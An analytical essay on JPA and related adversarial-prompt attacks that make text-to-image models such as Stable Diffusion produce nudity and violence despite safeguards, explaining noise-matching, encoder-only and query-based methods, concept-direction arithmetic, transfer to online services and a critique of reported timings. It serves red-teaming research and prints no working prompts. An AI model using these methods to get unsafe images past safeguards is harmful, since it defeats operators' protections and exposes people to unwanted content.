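# Controllable adversarial prompts against image generators, made without access to the diffusion model

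## How a prompt becomes an image, and where safeguards act

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, and DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, which are online services. These models learn from huge collections of web images, so they can produce sexual, violent or otherwise unwanted pictures, and their makers add safeguards to stop that. An adversarial prompt is one designed to get such a picture despite the safeguards.

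In *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024) claim that their attack of the same name (JPA) creates adversarial prompts without access to the target model and faster than earlier methods. They claim that these prompts defeat every common kind of safeguard and still produce images that match the original request. They also claim that a single number, the strength coefficient λ, controls how much of the unwanted content appears. Whether this is plausible depends on how a prompt becomes an image.

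### Removing noise, step by step

Stable Diffusion and similar image generators are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a real picture, and the network has to predict that noise. The training penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. Once the network predicts well at every noise level, it can start from pure noise and repeatedly predict the noise and subtract a little of it until a clean picture is left. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) explains that the model takes many small steps, usually around fifty, because estimating all the noise at once is extremely hard.

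Removing noise from the pixels directly takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimate that training the strongest pixel-based models takes the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor. They instead trained a separate network to compress pictures into a much smaller array, called the latent, and ran the whole noise-removal process there. A decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture in a single pass. Stable Diffusion follows this design. Its noise predictor is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the array in stages and enlarges it again.

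A third component, the text encoder, processes the prompt. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts the text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the U-Net. Stable Diffusion's developers instead used CLIP, an encoder OpenAI had already trained and published, without training it further. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures paired with captions so that a picture and a fitting caption receive similar embeddings.

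The embedding reaches the U-Net through layers called cross-attention. There the network compares each location in the latent with each token and mixes in information from the tokens that match best:

softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Q comes from the latent, K and V come from the embedding, and d is the length of the vectors the network compares. The network repeats this calculation at every step, so the embedding influences the picture from the rough layout to the last detail. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) mapped the contributions of cross-attention and other layers for two similar pictures of cars. The cross-attention contribution depended on whether the prompt included the word "car", while other layers helped to draw the car either way.

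The U-Net receives embeddings rather than words, so two texts with nearly the same embedding push it in nearly the same direction, even if their wording is very different. The attacks exploit the fact that the safeguard inspects wording while the generator uses embeddings.

One more piece of machinery makes the model follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, withheld the condition (here, the prompt) at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. When the model generates a picture, it makes both predictions at each step and combines them. In the notation that Gandikota and colleagues use:

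guided prediction = ε(z) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the current noisy latent, c is the prompt's embedding, ε(z) is the prediction without the prompt, ε(z, c) is the prediction with it, and α is the guidance strength. The overview *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the model ignores the prompt at α = 0, follows it in the ordinary way at α = 1, and exaggerates the difference the prompt makes when α is above 1. For example, if the prediction at one point of the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then at α = 5 the model uses 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.7. Ho and Salimans found that more guidance improves individual pictures but reduces their variety.

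### Where the safeguards act

An operator can apply safeguards before, during or after generation. A prompt filter blocks a request based on its text. Concept removal changes the model or its sampling so that the user still gets a picture, but without a chosen concept. An image checker is a classifier that blocks a finished picture before the user sees it.

The crudest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forget-Me-Not* that nobody can list every synonym and phrasing for a concept. They also considered deleting tokens from the model's dictionary, but warn that removing the tokens for "Hillary Clinton", for example, could spoil pictures of Bill Clinton.

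Stable Diffusion shipped with a checker that computes an embedding of the finished image, compares it with stored embeddings for 17 unwanted concepts, and withholds the image if any similarity passes a threshold. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, had to reverse-engineer the checker because its makers had documented it poorly and obscured how it worked. They found that it screens for sexual content but not for violence or gore. Users who run a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion can also remove the checker from the code.

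That weakness is the main argument for concept removal. Tests of JPA repeatedly use four methods, two of which act only during sampling. A negative prompt is a second text that names what should not appear. Its prediction replaces ε(z) in the guidance formula, so an α above 1 pushes the image away from the named content. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), by Schramowski and colleagues, keeps ε(z) and adds a third prediction for a text that lists unwanted content. It steers away from that content only in the parts of the latent where the prompt pushes towards it, and its strength settings range from weak to maximum.

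The other two methods change the network's weights, its learned numbers, through a short round of extra training called fine-tuning. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Gandikota and colleagues, trains a copy of the U-Net until its prediction for the concept equals the original model's guidance run in reverse, ε(z) − s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)], where s sets the strength. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) fine-tunes the U-Net to minimize its attention to the concept's tokens, which takes about 30 seconds for some concepts.

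ESD has two variants, and the choice between them matters because adversarial prompts for nudity usually do not mention it. ESD-x alters only the cross-attention layers, so the removal depends on what the prompt contains. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u, which alters the remaining layers, for nudity, because nudity should disappear even when the prompt does not mention it.

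A more radical option is to retrain the model on cleaned data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this, using 150,000 processor-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the same 4,703 risky prompts, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

None of the four removal methods changes the text encoder. ESD and FMN edit the U-Net, while SLD and negative prompts change only the calculations during sampling. Schramowski and colleagues note that even for Stable Diffusion 2.0, the filtering covered the diffusion model's training data but not the text encoder, which was already trained. CLIP therefore still assigns "nude" and "clothed" different embeddings, and an attacker can study the difference. Gandikota and colleagues write that nobody can circumvent ESD even with access to the weights. That is a fair claim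 about switching a safeguard off, which is the problem they were addressing, but it does not rule out that some unusual embedding still leads the edited U-Net to produce the erased concept.

These methods date from 2022 and 2023. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) still uses ESD as a comparison method, but *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images by a different sampling procedure. Results against ESD therefore apply to an older family of models.

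### What the attacker has to hold

Attacks differ in how much of the target they need, and a success means something different at each level.

| Access | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| Full weights | The whole model, including its intermediate signals and its gradients, which show how a small change in the prompt would change the result |
| Queries only | Prompts of the attacker's own and the pictures that come back |
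| Text encoder only | The embedding of any text, and gradients through the encoder, without the diffusion model |
| Nothing | Prompts from elsewhere, with no feedback from the target while preparing them |

A white-box attack uses the target model's weights, gradients or internal signals. A black-box attack uses at most its outputs. An attack prepared on a text encoder alone fits neither definition well, and researchers classify it differently. Ma and colleagues list two 2023 attacks that work on the CLIP encoder as black-box. One is by Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, and the other is Ring-A-Bell, from *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) classifies the first as white-box. *SteerDiff* (2024) counts Ring-A-Bell as white-box in one passage but discusses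 its results under a black-box heading in another, which may be a slip. Wei, Yuan and colleagues' survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) has a middle category, "gray-box", but its attacker obtains the U-Net's intermediate outputs, so encoder access alone doesn't fit there either.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains CLIP, which is public. Anyone who downloads CLIP therefore has an exact copy of one of the model's components, including its gradients, and can compute the embedding that the U-Net will receive. This weakens the case for calling the attack "black-box", although the attacker takes nothing from the target, since downloading CLIP requires no contact with anyone's image service.

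Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) object in *Erased but Exploitable* that Ring-A-Bell and the Zhuang attack need information about the target's text encoder, which a real service may not disclose. Their stricter definition allows the attacker to send prompts, view the returned images and use an independently obtained encoder, but not to access the target's own encoder.

How much the attacker knows about the system depends on the target. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP as its text encoder, so an attacker who prepares a prompt on CLIP knows that component exactly. When a service keeps its encoder secret, the attacker has to assume that encoder treats the text as CLIP does, and a success is evidence that the weakness carries over from one model to another. A high success rate against Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not predict a high rate against such a service. "Encoder-only attack" is the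 more useful name because it describes what the attacker needed without claiming how closely the target's encoder resembles the attacker's.

### Red teaming and the I2P prompts

Most of the people who publish these attacks want the safeguards to improve. Red teaming, a practice from computer security, means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points before someone hostile does. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) presents its attack as a debugging tool for developers and stresses that a red team differs from a real attacker because it can use everything it knows about the model. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) says that prompts found in advance help improve filters. Rando and colleagues conclude from their study of the image checker that developers should document safeguards openly so that outsiders can help repair them.

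*ART* (2024) argues for also testing models with harmless-looking prompts, because ordinary users will type them and they can produce unsafe images.

Most of the tests draw on Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a prompt set that grew out of the same concern. Schramowski and colleagues built it from prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. They searched Lexica, a public collection of generated pictures and their prompts, for 26 keywords under seven headings (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity). They collected up to 250 prompts per keyword, and 4,703 remained after they removed duplicates. Lexica's search matches pictures rather than wording, so a prompt could enter the set because of the picture it had produced, even if it sounded innocent. Only 1.5% of the prompts counted as toxic under an automatic toxicity score.

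Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced inappropriate pictures 39% of the time on this set, with rates from 34% to 52% depending on the category. This is strong evidence against relying on word lists. Negative prompts reduced the overall rate to 18%, and SLD at its maximum strength reduced it to 9%. These rates are based on two classifiers, one of which, Q16, tends to flag harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at about 9%, so the true rate with SLD at maximum strength may be close to zero.

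Later studies seldom use the whole I2P set. Ma and colleagues took 142 prompts for nudity and 90 for violence, while Komaei Koma and colleagues took the 200 that scored highest for nudity. Such selections favour prompts that already make an unprotected model produce unsafe images without an attack. An attack's success rate on I2P therefore means little unless we also know how often the unaltered prompts get past the same safeguard.

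## Why earlier attacks needed the model or a long search

Ma and colleagues argue that the most effective earlier attacks use the diffusion model's internal signals, which a service such as Midjourney does not release, and that attacks working without them take a long time to find a prompt. The need for access follows from what the attacks calculate, but the evidence for slowness is weaker because it comes mostly from a single table of timings.

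### Matching the predicted noise

Ma and colleagues claim that JPA beats two white-box attacks from 2023. *Prompting4Debugging* introduced P4D, and *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, which Ma and colleagues shorten to UnlearnDiff. Both attacks look for a prompt that makes the safeguarded model's noise prediction match a reference. Two models that start from the same noise and make the same prediction at every step produce the same picture, even if one has a safeguard meant to prevent it.

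P4D takes its reference from an unprotected copy of the model. It starts with a prompt c that makes ordinary Stable Diffusion draw the unwanted content, adds noise to the resulting latent, and has both models predict that noise. The unprotected model receives c and the safeguarded model receives a candidate prompt c′. P4D then adjusts c′ to reduce the squared difference:

‖ε(zₜ, c) − ε′(zₜ, c′)‖²

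Here zₜ is the latent at noise level t, ε is the unprotected model's prediction and ε′ is the safeguarded model's.

Trying candidates at random would rarely work, because CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ possible strings of just five. P4D instead computes a gradient backwards through the safeguarded U-Net and uses it to adjust the candidate's embedding so that the difference shrinks. Because embeddings vary continuously, an adjusted vector may not match any real token, so P4D repeatedly replaces each one with the nearest vector that does. The resulting prompts often make no sense as language.

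UnlearnDiff does without the unprotected copy. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can also classify pictures: add noise to a picture, let the model predict the noise under several descriptions, and choose the description that gives the smallest error. In symbols, the probability that description c fits picture x is proportional to

exp(−E‖n − ε′(xₜ, c)‖²)

where n is the noise actually added, xₜ is the noisy picture in latent form, and E is an average over noise levels and random draws of noise. Zhang and colleagues reversed the exercise. They fixed a picture that contains the unwanted content and searched for the text that the safeguarded model would "recognise" as its description. A proper classifier would weigh that text against every alternative, but the alternatives do not change as the search proceeds, so Zhang and colleagues used a mathematical bound to drop them. What remains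 is to minimise

E‖n − ε′(xₜ, c′)‖²

Training a diffusion model minimizes this same penalty by adjusting the weights for a fixed caption. UnlearnDiff instead adjusts the caption and leaves the weights unchanged.

The target picture does not have to come from the model under attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked ESD, which they had built on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they used target pictures from version 2.1, the success rate for nudity fell only from 76% to 74%. They also showed examples that worked with pictures from the web.

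### What the general form requires

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* derives a more general version of P4D's objective before abandoning it for a search on the text encoder. The derivation treats image generation as a random path from pure noise to a finished latent. It asks for an adversarial concept c̃ under which the safeguarded model would be about as likely to follow a given path as the unprotected model is under the original concept c. Minimising the gap between the two distributions of paths (their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) gives

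Σₜ E‖ρ · (ε(zₜ, c, t) − ε′(zₜ, c̃, t))‖²

where ρ is a weight and the sum covers every noise level. P4D is the special case that samples one noise level at a time instead of adding them all up.

To use this formula, the attacker needs the safeguarded model to compute ε′ and its gradient, and an unprotected model to supply ε. The two models need similar architectures, because subtracting one noise prediction from the other means little if the networks work in different latent spaces. The E is an average over random latents, so an accurate estimate may take many samples, each with its own pass through the U-Net.

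UnlearnDiff also matches noise, but its reference is noise that the attacker added, so it doesn't need the second model or the matching architecture that P4D's reference requires. It still needs the safeguarded model's weights and has to average over samples.

An attacker has less need for the safeguarded model when the safeguard acts only during sampling. *Prompting4Debugging* found that P4D improved when the guidance of SLD or a negative prompt was switched off during the search and back on for the test. Against SLD at maximum strength, one variant of P4D found working prompts in 41% of cases with the guidance off during the search, compared with 26% with it on. According to the paper, the guidance hides useful directions from the search without removing them. But SLD changes no weights, so with its guidance off it is Stable Diffusion 1.4. P4D was then comparing a public model with itself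 and looking for another text that produces the same prediction. An attacker could do that on their own copy of the model without knowing anything about the safeguard. This would not work in the same way against ESD, whose safeguard is in the weights.

### Searching without the diffusion model's internals

SneakyPrompt, an attack by Yang, Hui and colleagues, needs only the target's responses. The version that Ma and colleagues ran uses reinforcement learning. It tries altered prompts, scores each one by what the image generator returns, and shifts its later choices towards whatever scored well. The attack works against a service whose weights are secret, and it tests the whole system, including any prompt filter or image checker.

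Query-based attacks have to call the target repeatedly. Each attempt can require generating a full image, and the operator of an online service can see, count and limit the requests. A response is also much less informative than a gradient, because it gives one score for the whole prompt instead of a direction for every token. *Prompting4Debugging* compared P4D with an older query-based method by Maus and colleagues, which took three to five hours per prompt, while P4D took 20 to 30 minutes. The slower method usually found fewer working prompts, though against negative prompts for nudity it succeeded with four out of ten and P4D with three.

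An attack that uses only the text encoder needs neither the diffusion model's weights nor calls to it. QF-Attack (QF for "query-free"), by Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, adds a short string of characters to a prompt and scores each candidate by the CLIP embedding of the result. Its targeted form tries to move the embedding as if chosen words had been removed from the prompt, so that the image loses what they described. The Ring-A-Bell team and Ma and colleagues both adapted it for their comparisons by choosing to cancel words for harmless content. This is an indirect way to add nudity or violence, and poor results for QF-Attack in these tests partly reflect the adaptation. Ring-A-Bell itself adds a concept direction to the original prompt's embedding and searches for text whose embedding is close to the result.

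Both attacks normally use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate texts, scores them, and combines and randomly alters the better ones to make the next generation. This method works well for discrete choices such as characters and words, but it may need to score a very large number of candidates. It also doesn't use the encoder's gradients.

### The timing table

In their 2024 preprint, Ma and colleagues report the average time each attack takes to produce one adversarial prompt. The "random" row gives the time for a baseline that picks characters at random.

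| Attack | Minutes per prompt | Multiple of JPA's time | What the search uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPA | 6.72 | 1.0 | Text encoder |
| UnlearnDiff | 26.29 | 3.9 | Safeguarded model |
| Random | 29.08 | 4.3 | Not specified |
| P4D | 30.70 | 4.6 | Safeguarded and unprotected models |
| QF-Attack | 55.42 | 8.2 | Text encoder |
| SneakyPrompt | 59.18 | 8.8 | Responses from the target |
| Ring-A-Bell | 62.50 | 9.3 | Text encoder |

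(The preprint gives P4D's multiple as 4.7, but 30.70 divided by 6.72 is 4.6.)

On these figures, JPA is about four times as fast as its nearest rival. A speed advantage is plausible because JPA uses gradients and sends them only through the text encoder, which takes far less computation than running a U-Net. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the preprint doesn't name the graphics card or explain what the timings include.

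The random baseline gives the clearest reason to doubt the timing comparison. Picking a few random characters takes a computer a fraction of a second, so the other 29 minutes must have gone on something else, most likely generating pictures and checking them until one contained the unwanted content. Zhang and colleagues ran a random-text baseline of roughly this kind, with as many attempts per prompt as their optimised attacks had steps. It raised the success rate against ESD from 20% to 58%, so retrying alone helps an attacker considerably. If Ma and colleagues timed their random baseline this way, the comparison is fair only if JPA's 6.72 minutes also include generating and checking pictures until one succeeds, rather than just producing the text. They write that JPA produces a "successful" prompt in that time, which suggests some checking but doesn't show how much.

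The time listed for QF-Attack raises the same doubt. QF-Attack changes only a few characters and never needs the diffusion model, yet it supposedly takes twice as long as UnlearnDiff, which runs the U-Net throughout its search. Either the genetic search was extremely long or the reported time includes more than the search.

Ma and colleagues may have copied some of the numbers from earlier work. Zhang and colleagues had already reported 26.29 minutes for UnlearnDiff on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 card. Two independent timings are unlikely to agree to a hundredth of a minute, so Ma and colleagues probably copied that figure. If they did, the ratio of 3.9 means little unless they also timed JPA on an A6000. For P4D, Zhang and colleagues had measured 34.70 minutes, not 30.70. The difference could come from a new measurement or a mistyped digit. *Prompting4Debugging* reports 20 to 30 minutes, but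 with two A5000 cards.

Attack time also depends on the task. On the same A6000, UnlearnDiff averaged 26.29 minutes for nudity, violence and illegal activity, 31.32 for everyday objects and 38.87 for Van Gogh's style.

Ring-A-Bell may have come last because Ma and colleagues used the Ring-A-Bell-Union variant, which prepares prompts under three configurations and counts a success if any of them works. They do not say whether the 62.50 minutes covers all three. If it does, one configuration takes about 21 minutes, which would make Ring-A-Bell faster than either white-box attack.

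### One search, many targets

The time per prompt also doesn't reflect how often an attacker has to repeat the search. P4D and UnlearnDiff fit each prompt to one safeguarded model, and their standard procedure starts over for the next model. Ring-A-Bell and JPA create prompts without using the target model, so an attacker can try the same batch on any model.

The nudity test in the JPA preprint has 142 prompts and six safeguards (ESD, FMN, negative prompts and three strengths of SLD). UnlearnDiff needs a separate search for each safeguard, at 26.29 minutes per prompt, so covering all six would take about 373 hours. Ring-A-Bell takes 62.50 minutes per prompt but searches only once for all six, so it would need 148 hours. JPA would need 16. Ring-A-Bell takes less total time than UnlearnDiff only when there are three or more targets, so UnlearnDiff is the faster of the two for a developer testing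 a single model.

This calculation is a little unfair to the white-box attacks, because their prompts often work on other models too. In *Prompting4Debugging*, 95% of the prompts that one variant of P4D found against ESD also defeated SLD at maximum strength, and 62% defeated a negative prompt on Stable Diffusion 2.0. But only 18% of the prompts found against SLD at maximum strength worked on ESD. An attacker therefore gets the most use out of prompts prepared on the model that is hardest to attack. Prompts found against ESD also worked, on average, with about seven out of ten new samples of the random noise from which a picture starts.

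### Which limits come with the access

Calculating the noise-matching objective for a model requires that model's predictions, so an attacker needs them to prepare a prompt but not to use it. Ma and colleagues mark P4D and UnlearnDiff as inapplicable to online services, which is too strong for P4D. *Prompting4Debugging* took prompts that had defeated all four of its test safeguards and tried them on models it had not searched against. They produced nudity in 56% of cases with SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, in 31% with Midjourney and in 9% with DALL·E 3. JPA also attacks online services with prompts prepared elsewhere, but it needs less to prepare them.

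A query-based attack must call the target because it has no other source of feedback. The number of calls depends on the search method, so counting queries would measure the attack's efficiency better than timing it in minutes, which also depends on how quickly the target responds.

Encoder-only attacks don't have to be slow. Every attack discussed here has to produce real tokens, and the white-box attacks do this with gradients. Ring-A-Bell also tested a gradient method in place of its genetic algorithm, with mixed results for nudity. Success against negative prompts rose from 35% to 57%, but success against ESD fell from 36% to 12%. Ring-A-Bell chose the genetic algorithm for quality, and JPA uses a different method with the same kind of access.

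An encoder-only attack gets no feedback from the U-Net. CLIP gives a prompt the same embedding whether the diffusion model is unprotected, guided by SLD or fine-tuned by ESD. The search can find a prompt whose embedding is close to that of an unsafe one, but it cannot adapt to how a particular safeguard treats that embedding. The attacker can learn whether the prompt works only by running it on the target model.

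## Adding a concept to a prompt's embedding

An encoder-only attack gets no feedback from the diffusion model, so its designer has to decide in advance which embeddings are likely to produce the unwanted picture. To do this, Ma and colleagues assume that the difference between the embeddings of a text with a concept and a similar text without it stays roughly the same from one text to the next. If so, an attacker can compute the difference once and add it to any prompt's embedding.

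Adding concepts to embeddings is an older idea than image generators. In the standard example, the embedding of "king", minus that of "man", plus that of "woman", lies close to the embedding of "queen". *DOS* (2025), which proposes a way to draw several objects in one picture without blending them, does the same with images by subtracting CLIP's embedding of "bread" from that of "chocolate" and adding the result to the embedding of "pretzel". The generator then drew a chocolate-coated pretzel instead of a bread-like one.

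### From pairs of texts to a target

JPA starts with N pairs of opposites, which Ma and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT. In each pair, r⁺ expresses the concept and r⁻ its absence. If T is the text encoder, the concept direction is the average difference:

r = (1/N) · Σ [T(rᵢ⁺) − T(rᵢ⁻)]

A single difference contains the peculiarities of two words as well as the concept. Averaging the differences over several pairs partly cancels these peculiarities and keeps the concept they share.

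The second text has to describe the concept's opposite rather than negate the concept, because CLIP handles negation badly. *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that asking for a concept to be left out barely changed the prompt's embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIP encoder, because the word for the concept dominated it. "Snow" and "no snow" would make a poor pair, since the difference between their embeddings would contain little about snow.

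The attacker then chooses a strength coefficient λ and computes a target embedding for the prompt p:

target = T(p) + λ · r

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for snow and one for a harbour. (Stable Diffusion's embeddings have 77 × 768.) Each pair of texts describes a snowy place and a snowless one, and subtracting the snowless embedding from the snowy one gives (0.8, 0.1) for the first pair and (0.6, −0.1) for the second. The average of these differences is r = (0.7, 0). A prompt for a harbour has the embedding (0.1, 0.9), and adding λr to it gives the target (0.8, 0.9) when λ = 1 and (2.2, 0.9) when λ = 3.

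As λ grows, the harbour's number stays at 0.9, but its share of the whole embedding shrinks. Cosine similarity measures this effect. It is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The target's similarity to the original prompt falls from about 0.82 at λ = 1 to 0.48 at λ = 3, so adding more snow makes the target less faithful to the harbour.

A search then looks for ordinary text whose embedding lies near the target.

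JPA measures the closeness of embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so raising λ has a diminishing effect. In the snow example, raising λ from 0 to 1 rotates the target embedding by about 35 degrees, raising it from 1 to 3 rotates it by another 26, and raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 10. Beyond some point, the text that best matches the target hardly changes as λ grows. This fits Ma and colleagues' measurements, in which the success rate does not rise steadily with λ.

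In their 2024 preprint, Ma and colleagues trace the idea to classifier-free guidance. Several removal methods use guidance to steer the picture away from a concept, and Ma and colleagues asked whether they could use the same concept to steer it back. The two techniques are less alike than their formulas suggest, because guidance adds a difference between noise predictions at every step, while JPA adds a difference between embeddings once, before the U-Net runs. The U-Net responds nonlinearly to its input, so doubling λ need not double the effect on the picture.

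### What separates JPA from Ring-A-Bell

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (ICLR 2024) uses the same averaged difference and sum in different notation, with η as the strength coefficient. The two attacks differ in how they obtain the pairs and how they turn the target into text.

| | Ring-A-Bell | JPA |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Prompts with the concept, and versions rewritten without it | Opposites suggested by ChatGPT |
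| Measure of nearness | Squared distance | Cosine similarity |
| Resulting prompt | New text that replaces the original | The original prompt with extra text in front |
| Search | Genetic algorithm | Gradients through the text encoder |

The choice of measure changes what λ and η mean. The vectors (2.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.45) point the same way but differ in length, so they are different targets for Ring-A-Bell, which uses squared distance, but the same target for JPA, which compares only direction.

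The more important difference is that JPA keeps the original prompt. Ring-A-Bell's new text has to convey both the original scene and the added concept, and Ma and colleagues criticize its pictures for losing the original meaning. JPA keeps the original words to describe the scene, so the added text only has to supply the concept. However, JPA's search can change only a few words, so it may end further from the target than a search that can rewrite the whole prompt. JPA's search is faster, at least by Ma and colleagues' timings. Its contribution is therefore a better way of turning a target into text, since Ring-A-Bell already had the concept direction and a single number for its strength.

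### How far a concept is one direction

Theory gives a reason to expect concepts to behave like directions. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh study models that recognise familiar things in combinations they never saw in training, such as a person sitting on a cat. They prove that, under certain training conditions, each embedding must be a sum of one part per concept, and the directions for different concepts must be at right angles. The proof applies to an ideal model that handles every combination correctly and consistently.

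In real models, embeddings are only partly sums of separate parts. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and similar encoders on sets of pictures that vary in a few properties, such as shape, colour and position. Sums of separate parts explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.55, while directions for different concepts had about 0.1. These figures are indirect evidence about prompts because they come from embeddings of pictures, although CLIP's training aligns those with embeddings of text.

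A similarity of 0.54 means that two differences for the same concept typically point about 57 degrees apart. Averaging many differences gives a better estimate of the concept's direction than any single pair, though never an exact one. If the differences have equal length and a similarity of 0.54 to one another, their average has a similarity of about 0.73 (the square root of 0.54) to a new one. The low similarity between different concepts also helps the attacker, because adding one concept should disturb the rest of the prompt relatively little.

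Several removal methods treat one direction as too few to represent a concept. *CE-SDWV* (2025) uses a subspace spanned by several directions, and *SuMa* (2025) gives experimental support for this choice. *SuMa* erased a concept, then optimised a new token until the concept returned. Repeating this produced more tokens for the same concept, and it took at least three rounds to collect enough to span it. An average direction can still lie within such a subspace, but it misses the subspace's other directions.

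Ring-A-Bell concludes that building the direction from more pairs makes the attack stronger. This held for nudity, where success against ESD was 25% with the smallest set of pairs and 36% with the largest. For violence, however, success against ESD fell from 66% with pairs about blood to 54% when the paper added pairs about firearms and robbery. The paper's explanation is that the Q16 classifier detects blood especially easily. Another possibility is that a direction averaged over several kinds of violence falls between them and depicts none of them well.

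Combining concepts causes further problems. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) describes a safeguard that relies on the same assumption as JPA but subtracts an unwanted concept from the prompt's embedding instead of adding one. Subtracting the sum of several concepts' directions badly damaged the pictures, so the method encodes the unwanted concepts together in one phrase to avoid subtracting what they share more than once.

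An attack works if moving along a direction eventually makes the concept appear, but control also requires sensible pictures on the way. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Butt, Skierś and colleagues tested this with ordered attributes in FLUX.1, a newer family of image generators. They prompted the model for five levels of an attribute, such as hair from straight through wavy to coily, starting every picture in a set from the same noise. The model's internal signals for the middle levels did not lie on the line between the two ends. When the researchers moved along that line, the picture kept its original attribute for a while and then jumped to the other end.

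They did better with a curve fitted to all five levels, which reduced the FID from 47.9 to 28.6 on the fastest version of FLUX.1. The experiment changed signals inside the image generator, so it does not prove that CLIP's text embeddings curve in the same way. It does show that a direction can be accurate at both ends of a scale but inaccurate in the middle, where Ma and colleagues' claim of precise control is most open to doubt.

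### Reaching the target with real words

T(p) + λr is a sum of embeddings, and there may be no text whose embedding equals it. The larger λ is, the further the target may lie from the embedding of any real text. Suppose that no text in the snow example could score above 1 for snow. The target (2.2, 0.9) would be out of reach, but a text with the embedding (0.9, 0.37) would point in almost exactly the same direction. That text would be a near-perfect match by JPA's cosine measure, but not by squared distance.

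Concept words dominate CLIP embeddings, so text without the word "snow" should struggle to add as much snow to an embedding as the word itself does. But CLIP also picks up concepts that a prompt only implies. *TRCE* (2025) took a prompt that implied nudity without using the keyword and blocked the U-Net's attention to the end-of-text positions, which come after the prompt's last word. The embeddings at these positions gather meaning from the words before them. Leaving just one or two positions unblocked was enough to bring nudity back. A concept can thus reach the U-Net without its keyword and through a small part of the embedding.

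It is hard to predict how close the text must come to the target embedding. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025) speculates that even slight shifts in an embedding can change the result greatly. For an attacker, this could mean that a small shift toward the concept is enough, or that a small error in matching the target may ruin the attempt. The paper also learns its own direction using the diffusion model's noise predictions, so that it suits what the model draws, whereas JPA derives its direction from text alone.

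Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, give a rough measure of how much less successful a search is when it is restricted to real words. They erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring them back with two searches. Textual inversion invents a new word and can give it any vector, while UnlearnDiffAtk has to use real tokens. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept, and its last column covers concepts that the erasure should have left intact.

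| Removal method | Concept's name | Invented word | Real tokens | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

UCE erases a concept by rewriting the cross-attention weights with a formula, and RECE repeats this kind of edit for embeddings that still recover the concept. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model against them. Gradient ascent trains the model to be less likely to generate the concept.

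Against UCE, ESD-x and RECE, an invented word worked far more often than real tokens. The two searches also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the use of real tokens, and both had access to the edited model, which JPA does not. Even so, finding a point in the embedding space that works does not guarantee that a text prompt will work.

### What removal leaves behind

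Ma and colleagues write that removal methods leave unsafe concepts in the text embedding space. This is true by construction for ESD, FMN, SLD and negative prompts, which leave the encoder, and therefore T and r, unchanged. But it doesn't show what the edited U-Net does when it receives the target. The published JPA paper divides unsafe prompts into those a safeguard catches and those it misses, then looks for a way from the first group to the second, assuming that the second group isn't empty.

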